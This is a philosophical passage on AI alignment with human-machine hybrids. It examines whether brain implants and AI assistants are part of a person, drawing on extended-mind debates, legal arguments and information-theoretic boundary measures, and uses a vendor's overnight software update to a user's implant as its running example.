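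A more serious worry is that whoever assigns the roles decides who counts. Suppose the maker of Marta's implant uses a language model to turn her brain signals into fluent sentences. The maker is the operator and Marta is only the user. Both companies' rules generally rank an operator's or developer's instructions above a user's, so the maker would outrank her on the wording of her own speech. The companies' rules partly address this. Under Anthropic's constitution, for example, operators can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also consider the interests of people outside the conversation, which would cover Marta's son and his peanut allergy.

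That answer is sensible, but it goes beyond roles. The boy has no role in the conversation, and he deserves protection because peanuts would hurt him. A role can therefore make someone a principal, but the reason for protecting beneficiaries must be something other than their role. The kind of entity also matters at the top of the hierarchy. Mossakowski and Grass observe that the constitution allows Claude some independence, but see it as part of a general approach in which humans provide the ultimate goals and make the final decisions.

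Some philosophers also use roles and relationships to decide who should be protected. Leibo and colleagues, whose work Mossakowski and Grass discuss, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an AI agent might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions without being protected against shutdown. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* notes that the law can grant rights to anything, and has given ships a formal legal status because this was useful. The paper lists four approaches to the moral standing of robots, based on their properties, relational ethics, indirect duties and environmental ethics, and calls the properties approach the most widely accepted. A purely relational view has an uncomfortable consequence for people with implants, because their protection would depend on whether others continue to see them as one of us.

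### How people judge cyborgs

Little is known about whether people would see hybrids as moral agents or moral patients. Aleksandra Łukaszewicz and Paweł Fortuna report one relevant survey of 322 Polish citizens in Michałowska's collection *Crossing the Border of Humanity* (2022). The survey covered six characters: a human, a cyborg, a "fembot" (a robot in the form of a woman), a social robot, an animal and an algorithm. Respondents related the characters to twelve attributes, including creativity, kindness, self-control and gratitude. They also judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a person's death (a question about moral agents), and which they would find harder and more painful to hurt (a question about moral patients).

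Łukaszewicz and Fortuna conclude that people recognise both cyborgs and unmodified humans as moral agents and grant moral status by degrees. Their short report gives no scores or effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether or how far the cyborg ranked below the human, or how far it ranked above the robot. Łukaszewicz and Fortuna infer that society should base personhood on moral qualities rather than type of body, but acknowledge that such a test could also exclude some humans.

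Experiments by Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary, published in 2019, suggest that a device's purpose affects how people see its user. Participants tended to see people who used products to raise their mental abilities above the normal level as more robot-like and less capable of emotion, but not people who used the same products to restore a lost ability. If that pattern holds for implants, today's patients have little to fear from public opinion, though healthy people who later adopt the same technology may have more. Neither study measured views on whose instructions an AI system should follow, so there is no direct evidence on whether the public would accept a cyborg as a principal.

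Public opinion could not establish which rule is right, but it affects which rule a society is likely to adopt. The table applies the four rules to the five test cases. Most of its entries are inferences, because the writers who defend the rules seldom considered hybrids.

| Rule | Role in alignment | Read-only implant | Closed-loop implant | Decides through an AI assistant | Neurons on a chip | Fully replaced brain |
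|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being human | Principal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes if "human" means a member of society; no if it means living tissue |
| Being human | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if humans would want it on reflection | Yes if she is a principal; otherwise only if humans would want it |
| Being sentient | Principal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for Moret, if the chance of sentience is not negligible | Yes for Moret, on the same condition |
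| Being sentient | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chance is not negligible | Yes, if the chance is not negligible |
| Having a person's capacities | Principal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she could still decide alone | No | Yes, if the devices do the neurons' work |
| Having a person's capacities | Beneficiary | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| Occupying a role | Principal | Yes, as a user | Yes, together with the clinic | Yes, as a user | Only if someone connects it as a user | Yes, as a user |
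| Occupying a role | Beneficiary | Yes, as a user | Yes, as a patient | Yes, as a user | Only if society grants it protection | Yes, while others still treat her as a person |

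## Whether the machine part belongs to the person

An implant user is a principal under all four rules, but none of them determines whether the implant is part of her. Suppose Marta's AI assistant finds it could save battery power by switching her typing implant to a simpler decoder. If the decoder is part of Marta, the assistant would be altering its own principal and would need her permission, as a surgeon would. If the decoder is a separate aligned party, the assistant may instead have to correct it when it misreports her intentions.

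Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since 1998, mostly with a paper notebook as the example.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, ask where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. They compare three players of the video game *Tetris*, who each have to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. One rotates the shape in her head, another presses a button that rotates it on the screen, and a third has a neural implant that performs the rotation as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers argue from the implant as the easy case. They think it is clearly on a par with ordinary mental rotation, and ask why the button should be any different when it performs the same computation in a different place. They generalise this as the *parity principle*: if something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened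 inside, then it is part of the person's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Inga, whose memory is normal, hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto hears of it too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry explains his behaviour in the same way that her memory explains hers.

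This is the extended mind thesis, which holds that the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts it with *embedded cognition*, the view that surroundings shape a person's thinking without becoming part of it.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers set three conditions:

- *Constant availability*: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts on such matters without consulting it.
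- *Easy access*: he can get at the information without difficulty.
- *Automatic endorsement*: when he reads an entry, he believes it without further checking.

Clark and Chalmers also consider requiring that Otto once consciously accepted the information, and that it is in the notebook for that reason. They leave open whether this *past endorsement* is necessary, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing. Nyholm notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* that there is also a moral test, which is whether destroying or tampering with the object would amount to an assault on the person.

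### Software that learns and has a vendor

In *The Notebook*, a short story in Philosophy Now, Otto runs out of pages and his nephew gives him a laptop with a search program installed. Even that small change puts another person's work between what Otto wrote and what he reads, and an AI assistant puts a company's work there.

An assistant on a phone is at least as available as a notebook, and an implant is more so, but both may depend on a distant server. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend themselves into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services go down. This is a reason to be cautious about such extension, but hardly a reason to deny that it happens, because strokes and blows to the head also interrupt biological memory.

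Learning doesn't by itself disqualify an assistant either. An assistant that learns may answer the same question differently over time, but so may Inga, whose brain is always changing. The problem is that a vendor can update the model remotely, which in effect lets it write in Otto's notebook while he sleeps. Under the three main conditions, Otto would acquire a new belief as soon as the vendor wrote it, before he had read it. The past endorsement condition would prevent this, but it would also exclude nearly everything a generative model composes, since a user can't have accepted a sentence before it existed.

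Requiring automatic endorsement also has the odd effect that the less a user checks her assistant's answers, the better the assistant qualifies as part of her mind. None of the conditions concerns whose interests the tool serves. If a sponsor paid to have Otto's notebook send him to a different museum, the notebook would still meet all three conditions as long as he never noticed.

*4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) reviews arguments by several philosophers that the extended mind literature overlooks such cases. Haraldsen points out that older aids to thinking, such as memory techniques, served the goals of the people who used them, whereas companies design many digital systems to pursue commercial goals that may conflict with the user's. He calls this influence "economic agency". Slaby uses "mind invasion" for the way institutions and their technology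 can shape people's feelings and habits from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Aagaard criticises a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their tools cooperate.

A commercially biased assistant may still be part of the user's mind. Brains contain addictions and compulsions that work against their owners, and we still count them as parts of the person. But an outside AI cannot treat everything in the user's extended mind as an expression of what she wants, because the vendor of her assistant could then give that AI orders through her.

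### Coupling and belonging

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that an object isn't part of a person's thinking just because it interacts closely with that person. In "Defending the Bounds of Cognition", a chapter in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), they accuse defenders of the extended mind thesis of inferring otherwise, which they call the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. They mock the inference by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to a mathematician.

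They want a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that separates thinking from other processes. Their main candidate is *non-derived content*. The marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people share conventions about writing, whereas Inga's brain states don't get their meaning from any convention. They add that the notebook doesn't behave like human memory, since people tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, while a notebook preserves every item equally well.

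Clark replies that coupling isn't meant to make the pencil itself think, just as no single neuron thinks. A neuron belongs to a mind because of what it contributes to a larger system, and he claims the same for the notebook. As for content, people can picture written words and diagrams in their heads, so conventional symbols are sometimes part of thinking that everyone would call internal. The quirks of human memory also seem a poor test of what counts as memory, since a Martian whose memory worked differently could presumably still remember things.

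Clark's reply answers the joke about the pencil, but he still has to say what kind of contribution makes something part of someone's mind. Trust and availability are weak criteria for AI. A pencil can only contribute to thinking as part of a larger system, whereas a chatbot can produce the entire answer, which makes it look more like another worker than like a neuron. According to Nyholm, Chalmers himself has argued in a talk that a system like ChatGPT may operate too independently to extend its user's mind. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a category separate from extension for cases, such as drawing or writing, in which generative AI supplies part of what the person is producing.

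Clark is more optimistic in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems that readily absorb non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about the threats and promises of AI. In an interview quoted by Downes, he says that externally stored information counts as part of the mind if it is properly integrated with what the "bio-core" knows, and he expects more personalised AI to make this routine. If he is right about human nature, it would be a mistake to treat every dependence on AI as a loss of the real self. But people also naturally form companies and marriages, and that alone doesn't make a colleague or spouse part of one's mind. We would still need a separate argument to establish whether a particular assistant is properly integrated.

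The dispute matters less for implants than for chatbots. Adams and Aizawa object to counting notebooks as part of the mind, but they don't claim that only biological tissue could think. Both sides might therefore accept a device in the skull as part of the mind, if it does the right kind of processing.

### From outsourcing to absorption

*AI Extenders*, by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, gives the most useful account of the cases in between. They object to the usual picture of humans and AI as separate systems whose goals need aligning, because much AI works as a tool within human thinking. They define a *cognitive extender* as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to a person to enable or improve her cognition, and whose benefit disappears when the element is removed. An *AI extender* is a cognitive extender that uses AI. Removing an extender sometimes leaves the person worse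 off than before she had it, because she has since lost a skill.

They write *A* for the person and *E* for the AI, and distinguish several arrangements:

- *A ← E*: the AI replaces the person in the task.
- *A + E*: the two collaborate as separate agents.
- *A[E]*: the AI extends the person, who still acts as one individual.
- *Aᴱ*: the person has internalised what the AI does and no longer needs it.
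- *A[∅]*: the extender is gone, and the person has to manage without it.

Translation illustrates the range. Someone who leaves a whole novel to a translation program has outsourced the task. If she learns some elegant phrases from the result, she has internalised part of the program's skill. Extension lies between the two. She might work through the text with the program, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting it where she knows it tends to fail, and together they may translate better than either could alone. Hernández-Orallo and Vold insist that this is extension only if the program lacks autonomy, and that otherwise it is collaboration.

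A person who uses an AI assistant to make decisions could be almost anywhere on this continuum. The assistant extends her if she tests its suggestions against her own experience, but if she has it write a letter to her sister and sends the result without reading it closely, she has outsourced the letter. This conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's conditions, under which accepting a tool's output uncritically helps the tool qualify as part of the person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's test is better for deciding whose wishes an instruction expresses, because an outside AI learns more about what someone wants from a suggestion she has corrected than from one she has accepted without checking.

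A read-only implant behaves like an extender. The decoder does nothing useful without the user, and she loses control of the cursor when the decoder stops. The implant may not strictly meet the definition, though, because Hernández-Orallo and Vold reserve the term for things outside the head and exclude "neural interventions". The definition would then split a single device awkwardly, excluding the electrodes but possibly including the software on a nearby laptop that interprets their signals.

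The closed-loop implant fits even less well. In their examples, the more closely a system is joined to a person, the less it does by itself. A responsive stimulator for epilepsy is joined very closely to her brain, yet it acts without instruction from her. Closeness and autonomy can therefore vary independently, and both affect whether an AI system should treat the device's actions as hers.

Clark holds that even when thinking extends beyond the organism, the organism remains its core. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and describes *human-extended machine cognition*, in which a machine is at the centre and people extend it. The DishBrain experiment, which used neurons on a chip, could equally be described as neurons extended by a computer or as a computer extended by neurons. Neither description includes a person to whom the parts could belong.

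The woman whose brain is replaced part by part begins as *A* with a small *E*. Each operation leaves less of *A*, until the devices have nothing left to extend. She hasn't internalised them either, because internalising a tool means that the brain can do without it. If she still exists, the devices are what she thinks with, and calling them her tools makes no more sense than calling a brain its owner's tool. The next section discusses formal tests of whether measurements of a system could locate its boundary without relying on such descriptions.

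### Being more intelligent and seeming so

When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Aja Huang, one of its developers at DeepMind and a strong amateur player, placed the stones for it. Nyholm asks whether Huang had acquired the ability to beat the champion. Nyholm also imagines a man who barely knows the rules and receives the moves through a hidden earbud. To Lee, this man would seem a genius.

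If AlphaGo counts as part of the man's mind, his mind really has improved. If it is too independent to count, Nyholm suggests that the man has become "artificially intelligent", meaning that he behaves as though he had great natural ability but doesn't have it. Nyholm makes the same distinction for groups. AI might extend a group's shared mind, or the members might only behave as if it had.

To decide between them, he considers whether the person deserves praise. People usually earn praise through effort, talent or sacrifice, and passing on AlphaGo's moves involves none of these. That seems right about the stone-mover, but deserving praise is a doubtful test of what belongs to someone. Inga deserves no praise for remembering an address, yet the memory is still hers. Likewise, when a paralysed person moves a cursor, the movement can be hers even if she didn't struggle to make it.

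A better test for an AI system that takes instructions is what the person could explain or correct. The stone-mover can't say why a move is good or notice a bad one, so we learn about AlphaGo from his moves, but very little about him. Other players did learn from such programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that professional players' decisions became better and more novel after superhuman Go programs appeared. A player who has learned a strategy this way keeps it when the computer is off, so we can call it hers without relying on the extended mind thesis.

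### Bublitz on devices that become part of the person

The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz asks whether AI can become part of a person in law as well as in philosophy. He calls this *empersonification*, meaning that the device becomes part of an existing person, not that the AI becomes a person itself.

His example is an implant whose algorithms infer a patient's mood from her brain activity and change it by stimulation, without any conscious input from her. He begins with the mental capacities the law requires before a person can exercise rights for herself, such as reasoning, understanding norms, controlling herself, and forming and expressing a will.

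The main argument begins with the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which protects the integrity of the person and explains this as the integrity of body and mind. Body and mind are therefore parts of the person. A device can become part of the body if it is integrated with the body's functions, as many people accept for artificial limbs and pacemakers. It can become part of the mind if it does something that would count as mental when done by the brain. Since a part of a part is a part of the whole, such a device is part of the person.

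Bublitz can argue that an implant is part of the person without relying on the whole extended mind thesis. The usual objection to counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind is that it lies outside his skin, which isn't true of an implant. An opponent would have to insist that every part of a person must be organic, and Bublitz sees no good argument for that. Cloud computing makes the question harder, because if the implant sends its data to a server at night, the AI there might also be part of the patient's mind. But the same server may be processing many patients' data, and a mechanism arguably shouldn't belong to several persons at once.

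Some readers will find this too broad, since by the same reasoning fingernails are parts of persons. Bublitz offers a narrower version, limited to the capacities that make someone a person. If a person can communicate or control herself, the mechanisms that realise this capacity must be hers, since it is otherwise unclear in what sense she has it. A device that supplies such a capacity therefore belongs to her even on the narrow view.

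This narrower argument is the stronger of the two for alignment, because it protects the capacities that a principal uses to give instructions. Its weak point is the word "realise", since a power station also enables an implant user to communicate, and nobody would call it part of her. Bublitz therefore has to separate mechanisms that make up a capacity from those that only support it, a distinction that Adams and Aizawa insisted on. A decoder that turns intentions into words seems fairly clearly to be part of the capacity, but the status of a server that retrains the decoder once a month seems unclear.

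Bublitz deliberately leaves out how the device feels to its user. Users may experience their moods as alien, or wonder whether they are cheerful because of good news or because of the electrodes. He thinks these experiences deserve study but do not settle the legal question, because legal personhood is a status that others ascribe, regardless of how a person sees herself. He concedes that a self-learning device may remain a kind of "enclave", integrated with a person yet partly independent of her.

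Three legal consequences follow if he is right.

If the device is part of the person, damaging it could be assault rather than property damage, and there might be a duty to repair it when it fails.

Since the abolition of slavery, nobody can own another person, and Bublitz extends this to a person's parts, including implants. A manufacturer that kept title to an implant until the patient had paid for it would lose that title, and so would an insurer that had bought it for her. Copyright in the software would also be limited. The user would have the right to run, inspect and alter the code in her own device, to see the data it reads out, and to control what happens to the data afterwards. No licence agreement could remove these rights, but the maker could still forbid her to copy the code for others.

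Bublitz's proposal would change the position of Marta, whose implant's maker can, as an operator, outrank her under AI companies' rules. The proposal could end the maker's property rights in her device but leave her just as dependent on the maker. A right to alter the decoder wouldn't give her the skill to do it safely, and she would still need somebody to maintain the implant.

A person is responsible for what an integrated device leads her to do, just as she is for impulses from her unconscious. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease makes some patients hypersexual. If such a patient breaks the law, Bublitz holds him responsible as long as he had enough self-control to refrain, even though the stimulation caused the desire. The cause of the desire may still affect his sentence. Bublitz argues that people can't claim stronger protection for a device because it is integrated and then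 disown its effects. He would allow a new excuse for sudden changes that overwhelm someone, provided it also covered comparable changes with other causes.

### An identity of the device's own

We can protect a device from interference without treating it as part of a person. In *Disruption, technology and the question of (artificial) identity*, Babushkina and Votsis (2021) argue that a device can acquire an *artificial identity* when someone has trained it with her own data and adjusted it to her habits, so that replacing it would disrupt her life. Two tablets are interchangeable when they leave the factory, but after years of use, one may be irreplaceable to its owner.

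Babushkina and Votsis say the device's identity exists "for us", meaning that it consists of real settings and memories but would have no point without the user. The device has no interest in staying the same. Simply because of what they are, people and animals have a right not to be mutilated or psychologically altered, whereas the device's right to persist derives entirely from the harm that changing it would do to the user. Babushkina and Votsis still treat the device's identity as distinct from the user's. Software can move to new hardware or run on several machines at once, and its memory can change in an instant, none of which is true of a person.

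Their example is Alan, who has built his working life around a laptop and its calendars, notes and reminders. A routine update breaks this system and loses some of his data. He can replace most of the parts, but the system he relied on is gone. They compare such updates to a builder who returns your house every year to its state before you moved in. They want developers to assess the effects on users before changing software, and to avoid unsolicited changes that disrupt people's lives. They also endorse the idea of *extended assault*, Carter and Palermos's term for deliberately wrecking a device that another person thinks with.

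This account has a practical advantage over Bublitz's because it lets an outside AI treat the device as off limits without taking the device's output for the user's own voice. It gives less guidance on what to do when the device itself is the problem. If Marta's assistant had become attuned to her over ten years and was now quietly isolating her from her friends, its identity would be no reason to leave it alone, because the right to persist exists only for her benefit.

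The same device can also support or weaken a person's ability to act responsibly. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, define a moral agent as someone who can choose freely, deliberate using moral reasons, and act on the result. They then imagine devices that affect each ability. Mari, who has a severe personality disorder, can't control her impulses without a shirt that helps her. Riku wants to consider other people's feelings but can't read them, so a smart helmet detects them for him. Reko had no such difficulty, but he adopts an assistant to organise his busy days and gradually finds that it is making his choices. Jari's memory aid feeds him vivid scenes that never happened, and he starts to base moral decisions on them.

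Telakivi and colleagues find it natural to include Mari's shirt in the agent, because without it she would not be a moral agent in that part of her life. With Reko, it seems more natural to say that the device suppresses an agent who was already there. They defend treating the two differently, even if both devices are equally involved in their users' thinking. What belongs to an agent depends on which capacities make her one, so a device belongs to her if it supplies such a capacity but not if it blocks one.

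The rule matches Bublitz's narrow argument, and it would stop a manipulative vendor from shifting blame to its customer. It works less well when one device does both. If Riku's helmet reads faces well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, it would be odd to say that it stopped being part of him overnight. It seems better to say that the helmet is part of Riku and is working badly, just as a faulty eye is still an eye.

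Telakivi and colleagues also cite an argument by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink that the main questions about privacy, manipulation and responsibility remain however the device is classified. The questions do remain, but their answers can depend on the classification. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that where the law forbids an autonomous system or requires a human in charge, a company could give the job to a human extended by AI and leave her with the blame. The AI's mistakes look like hers if it is part of her, whereas treating it as separate lets people ask who built it and why she was told to rely on it.

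### A vendor's update overnight

Suppose Marta has epilepsy and an implant that reads her brain activity and advises her each morning whether it is safe to drive. She has followed its advice for five years without questioning it. One night the vendor updates the implant's software. The next morning her brain activity is much the same as the day before, but the implant now advises her not to drive, and she tells her AI assistant to cancel a visit to her sister.

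There are several possible reasons for the change. The old version may have misread a worn electrode and underestimated her risk. Or the vendor's lawyers may have lowered the acceptable risk of a seizure from 2% to 0.5%. Or a taxi company may have paid the vendor to keep customers out of their cars.

If the implant is a separate system, Marta is its principal and it should advise her according to her own standards. Correcting for the worn electrode is maintenance, because it brings the advice closer to those standards. The lawyers' new limit replaces her attitude to risk with theirs, so the implant is misaligned until she agrees to it. The taxi company's version works against her. In every case, her AI assistant can treat the advice as a report from a third party. The assistant should tell her that the software changed overnight, if it knows, and ask whether she still wants to cancel.

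If the implant is part of Marta, the vendor has operated on her. The correction resembles a minor medical procedure, which is acceptable if she has agreed to repairs of that kind. The new limit has made her more timid while she slept. This is an intrusion, even if the vendor meant well, unless she gave informed agreement, in which case the principal has chosen to change herself. A licence clause that permits all future updates shouldn't count as agreement, since on Bublitz's account she cannot sign away control over parts of herself. The taxi company's version is the worst kind of intrusion, because it uses her judgement to sell her something.

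The two classifications therefore agree about the worn electrode and the taxi company, at least on whether the update is acceptable. They differ most over the new limit, which is a product fault under one and a wrong against Marta's person under the other. An update is maintenance if it helps the device apply her standard, and something more serious if it gives the device a different one. Babushkina and Votsis's emphasis on disruption could miss this difference. Alan noticed at once that his system was broken, but Marta may feel no disruption, and a change to her standard is most dangerous when it goes unnoticed.

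In practice, one update to a learned model may do both, and the vendor may not know exactly what has changed. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend certifying an extender for normal use, and especially for when it changes or stops working. For Marta, this could mean running the old and new versions on the same recordings and showing her where their advice differs. She should also be able to return to the old version, unless it is unsafe. An urgent security repair could go ahead on her earlier consent, as long as it didn't change the advice.

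Marta's AI assistant can treat the implant as part of her, in the sense that nobody may tamper with it, and still compare the implant's output with what she has long wanted. A part of her can be wrong about what she wants. Checking may seem like second-guessing its principal, since if the implant is part of Marta, then she has decided to cancel. But a good assistant would also check before acting on her decision if it knew that someone had slipped a drug into her coffee, even though that decision would still come from her own brain.

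Responsibility works in a similar way. If the update had made the implant less cautious, and Marta had driven, had a seizure and hit a cyclist, then on Bublitz's view the implant's error would count as her own misjudgement. The ordinary excuses would still apply, though, and we don't usually blame a driver for a seizure she had no reason to expect. The vendor would remain answerable for what it did to her, as someone who drugs a driver is. Marta would be in a much worse position if she had used her right to alter the code to raise the limit herself.

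## Formal tests for where an agent ends

Arguments about notebooks and implants depend heavily on how people describe the case. Some researchers instead try to find an agent's boundaries by measurement. They record how the parts of a system change over time, or alter one part and watch the others, and then calculate which parts belong together. If this worked for hybrids, Marta's AI assistant could use data from her brain, her implant and the vendor's server to compute where Marta ends.

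None of the researchers discussed below has calculated such a boundary for a person and a device. They designed their tests for organisms, ecosystems or AI agents, so most conclusions about hybrids drawn from these tests are inferences.

Two of the approaches measure information in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. I(X; Y | Z) is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z, so it is zero when Y adds nothing to what Z reveals about X. A small t marks the present moment, and t+1 marks the next one.

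### Markov blankets and Critch's boundaries

In a statistical model, the *Markov blanket* of a variable is a set of other variables whose states, once known, leave nothing more to learn about that variable from the rest of the model. If the world affects a brain only through the senses, and the brain affects the world only through the muscles, the states of the senses and muscles form a Markov blanket between the brain and the world.

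Friston and his colleagues made the Markov blanket central to the free energy principle, the theory behind active inference. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) credit them with defining which variables count as sensory and which as active. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) use the blanket to decide whether things like Otto's notebook are part of a mind. They claim it provides a precise criterion without assuming the answer in advance. On their account, minds have several nested boundaries, some of which include objects in the environment.

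Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed a version for AI alignment in his "Boundaries" sequence on the forum LessWrong. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, he divides the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- V, the *viscera*, is the inside of the living system.
- A, the *active boundary*, is the part of its surface that the inside mainly controls, such as its actions.
- P, the *passive boundary*, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as its perceptions.
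- E is the environment.

A perfect boundary lets the environment influence the inside only through P, and lets the inside influence the environment only through A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leaks in each direction:

- *Infiltration* is I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ). It measures how much the environment helps to predict the system's next inner state and action, for someone who already knows its inner state, actions and perceptions.
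- *Exfiltration* is I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ). It measures how much the inner state helps to predict what happens outside, for someone who already knows the actions, the perceptions and the environment.

These are the values for one step. To get a figure for a longer period, one can take their average or their maximum.

With a typing implant, Marta's brain would be V, the characters the implant types would be A, and what she sees on the screen would be P. If the vendor's server changes how the decoder turns brain signals into characters, the server influences A without going through her eyes, which counts as infiltration. The measure seems to capture why remote updates are worrying.

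The test works less well for a closed-loop implant that changes Marta's mood with pulses she can't feel. P, the passive boundary, contains whatever the environment controls at the system's surface, whether or not anyone perceives it. If the electrodes belong to P, the pulses enter through it and don't count as infiltration, however much they change her. A device that manipulates its user can therefore still get a low score.

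### Information that a system carries forward

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, start from the idea that an individual carries information from its past into its future. They want a method that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what kind of life to expect, so it does not rely on membranes, genes or reproduction. In their account, individuality can come in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals. They allow that ant colonies, viruses and "technological systems" could be individuals, but they do not work through a case that combines a human and a machine.

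Let S be the state of the candidate individual and E the state of everything else in the model. Krakauer and colleagues define three quantities:

- *Organismal individuality*, I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.
- *Colonial individuality*, I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ), is how much the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- *Environmental determination*, I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

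A system with no environmental determination is *informationally closed*. It can still interact with its surroundings, as long as their effects on it can be predicted from its own state.

Organismal and colonial individuality are easiest to tell apart when the system and the environment act in combination. Suppose a cell switches on only if its own state differs from that of its surroundings. If each state is random, neither one predicts the cell's next state, but together they determine it. Organismal individuality is then zero and colonial individuality is one bit. Krakauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with two interacting on-off units, where organismal individuality mostly faded and colonial individuality appeared as the combined effect grew stronger. A person and an AI assistant who achieve together what neither could do alone might also look more like a colony than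 an organism.

"The Information Theory of Individuality" (Krakauer et al., 2014 preprint) proposes finding a boundary by starting with a small system and adding parts until further additions no longer help to predict the system's future. Adding metabolism to a description of an animal's movements should help, but adding a second animal's limbs probably wouldn't. If the environment largely determines the system's future, Krakauer and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong unit was picked.

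The 2020 paper by Krakauer and colleagues is more cautious. Its two individuality measures can never fall when the system grows, so they do not by themselves show where to draw the boundary. A precise boundary would require a penalty for size, and the paper leaves the choice of penalty open. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the same approach to model ecosystems, uses a stricter criterion. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding anything would make the prediction worse.

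### Two bits and a vendor's server

In an example constructed for this report, person H and device D each hold one bit, and the two bits are fair and independent. At every step, each copies the bit the other held at the previous step.

With a boundary around H alone, her next bit is D's present bit, which can't be predicted from her own. I(Hₜ₊₁; Dₜ | Hₜ) is therefore 1 bit per step, and her organismal individuality is zero. With a boundary around both, no information enters and the pair retains both bits indefinitely, so this measure rates the hybrid as a perfect individual and the person as a poor one.

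If D instead copies a fresh random bit R from the vendor's server at each step, while H still copies D, one new bit enters the pair per step, because I(Hₜ₊₁, Dₜ₊₁; Rₜ | Hₜ, Dₜ) is 1. Only a boundary that includes the server is then closed, assuming the server generates its random bits internally.

| Boundary around | Arrangement | Bits entering per step | Bits the unit carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
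| H | H and D copy each other | 1 | 0 |
| H and D | H and D copy each other | 0 | 2 |
| H | D copies the server | 1 | 0 |
| H and D | D copies the server | 1 | 1 |
| H, D and the server | D copies the server | 0 | 2 |
| D and the server | D copies the server | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who widens the boundary until it closes will therefore include the vendor's server in the agent. In the general formula for environmental determination, moving D inside the boundary removes the 1 bit that flowed from D to H but adds the 1 bit that flows from the server to D, so the total is unchanged. If the server took its bits from other customers instead of generating them, the boundary would have to include those customers too.

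The case for counting H as part of the agent is weaker in the table's last row, because the device and the server already form a closed unit without her. Including her raises the information carried forward from 1 bit to 2, but only because she stores an old server bit for one more step. She doesn't influence anything else in the system.

Critch's measures give a different result for the same arrangement. If H is the viscera, D the passive boundary and the server the environment, infiltration is zero, because every bit from the server reaches H through D. If D is instead part of the active boundary, infiltration is 1 bit, because the server determines her "actions". In the original arrangement, where D copied H, D could be part of the active boundary without any leak.

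Critch's division separates a device that expresses H's state from one that only delivers the vendor's, whereas informational closure puts all of them in one unit. This contrast is useful for an AI that takes instructions from H, but Critch's division does not show that what D expresses is what she wants.

### Systems that would adapt

Krakauer's measures are based on patterns in what a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their *policy*, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same shape if the pipe were wider.

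The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left and let the mouse learn this over many trials, it will start to go left, which shows that its choice is a decision.

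In a further intervention, the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues present an algorithm that uses such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals they serve, and then assigns connected decisions and goals to the same agent. They prove that the algorithm identifies agents correctly under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally.

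By this test, many devices are agents only together with the people who made them. If a heater started to cool the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only when its design process is included. The same is true of most AI systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning.

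Suppose the taxi company pays for Marta's implant to advise her against driving. The installed software would give the same advice if the payments stopped, so a test of the device alone would find no agent working for the company. A test that included the vendor would show that the advice depended on the payments. The boundary again grows to include the vendor, but for a better reason than in the bit-copying example, because the test identifies a goal behind the device's behaviour and may show that it isn't Marta's.

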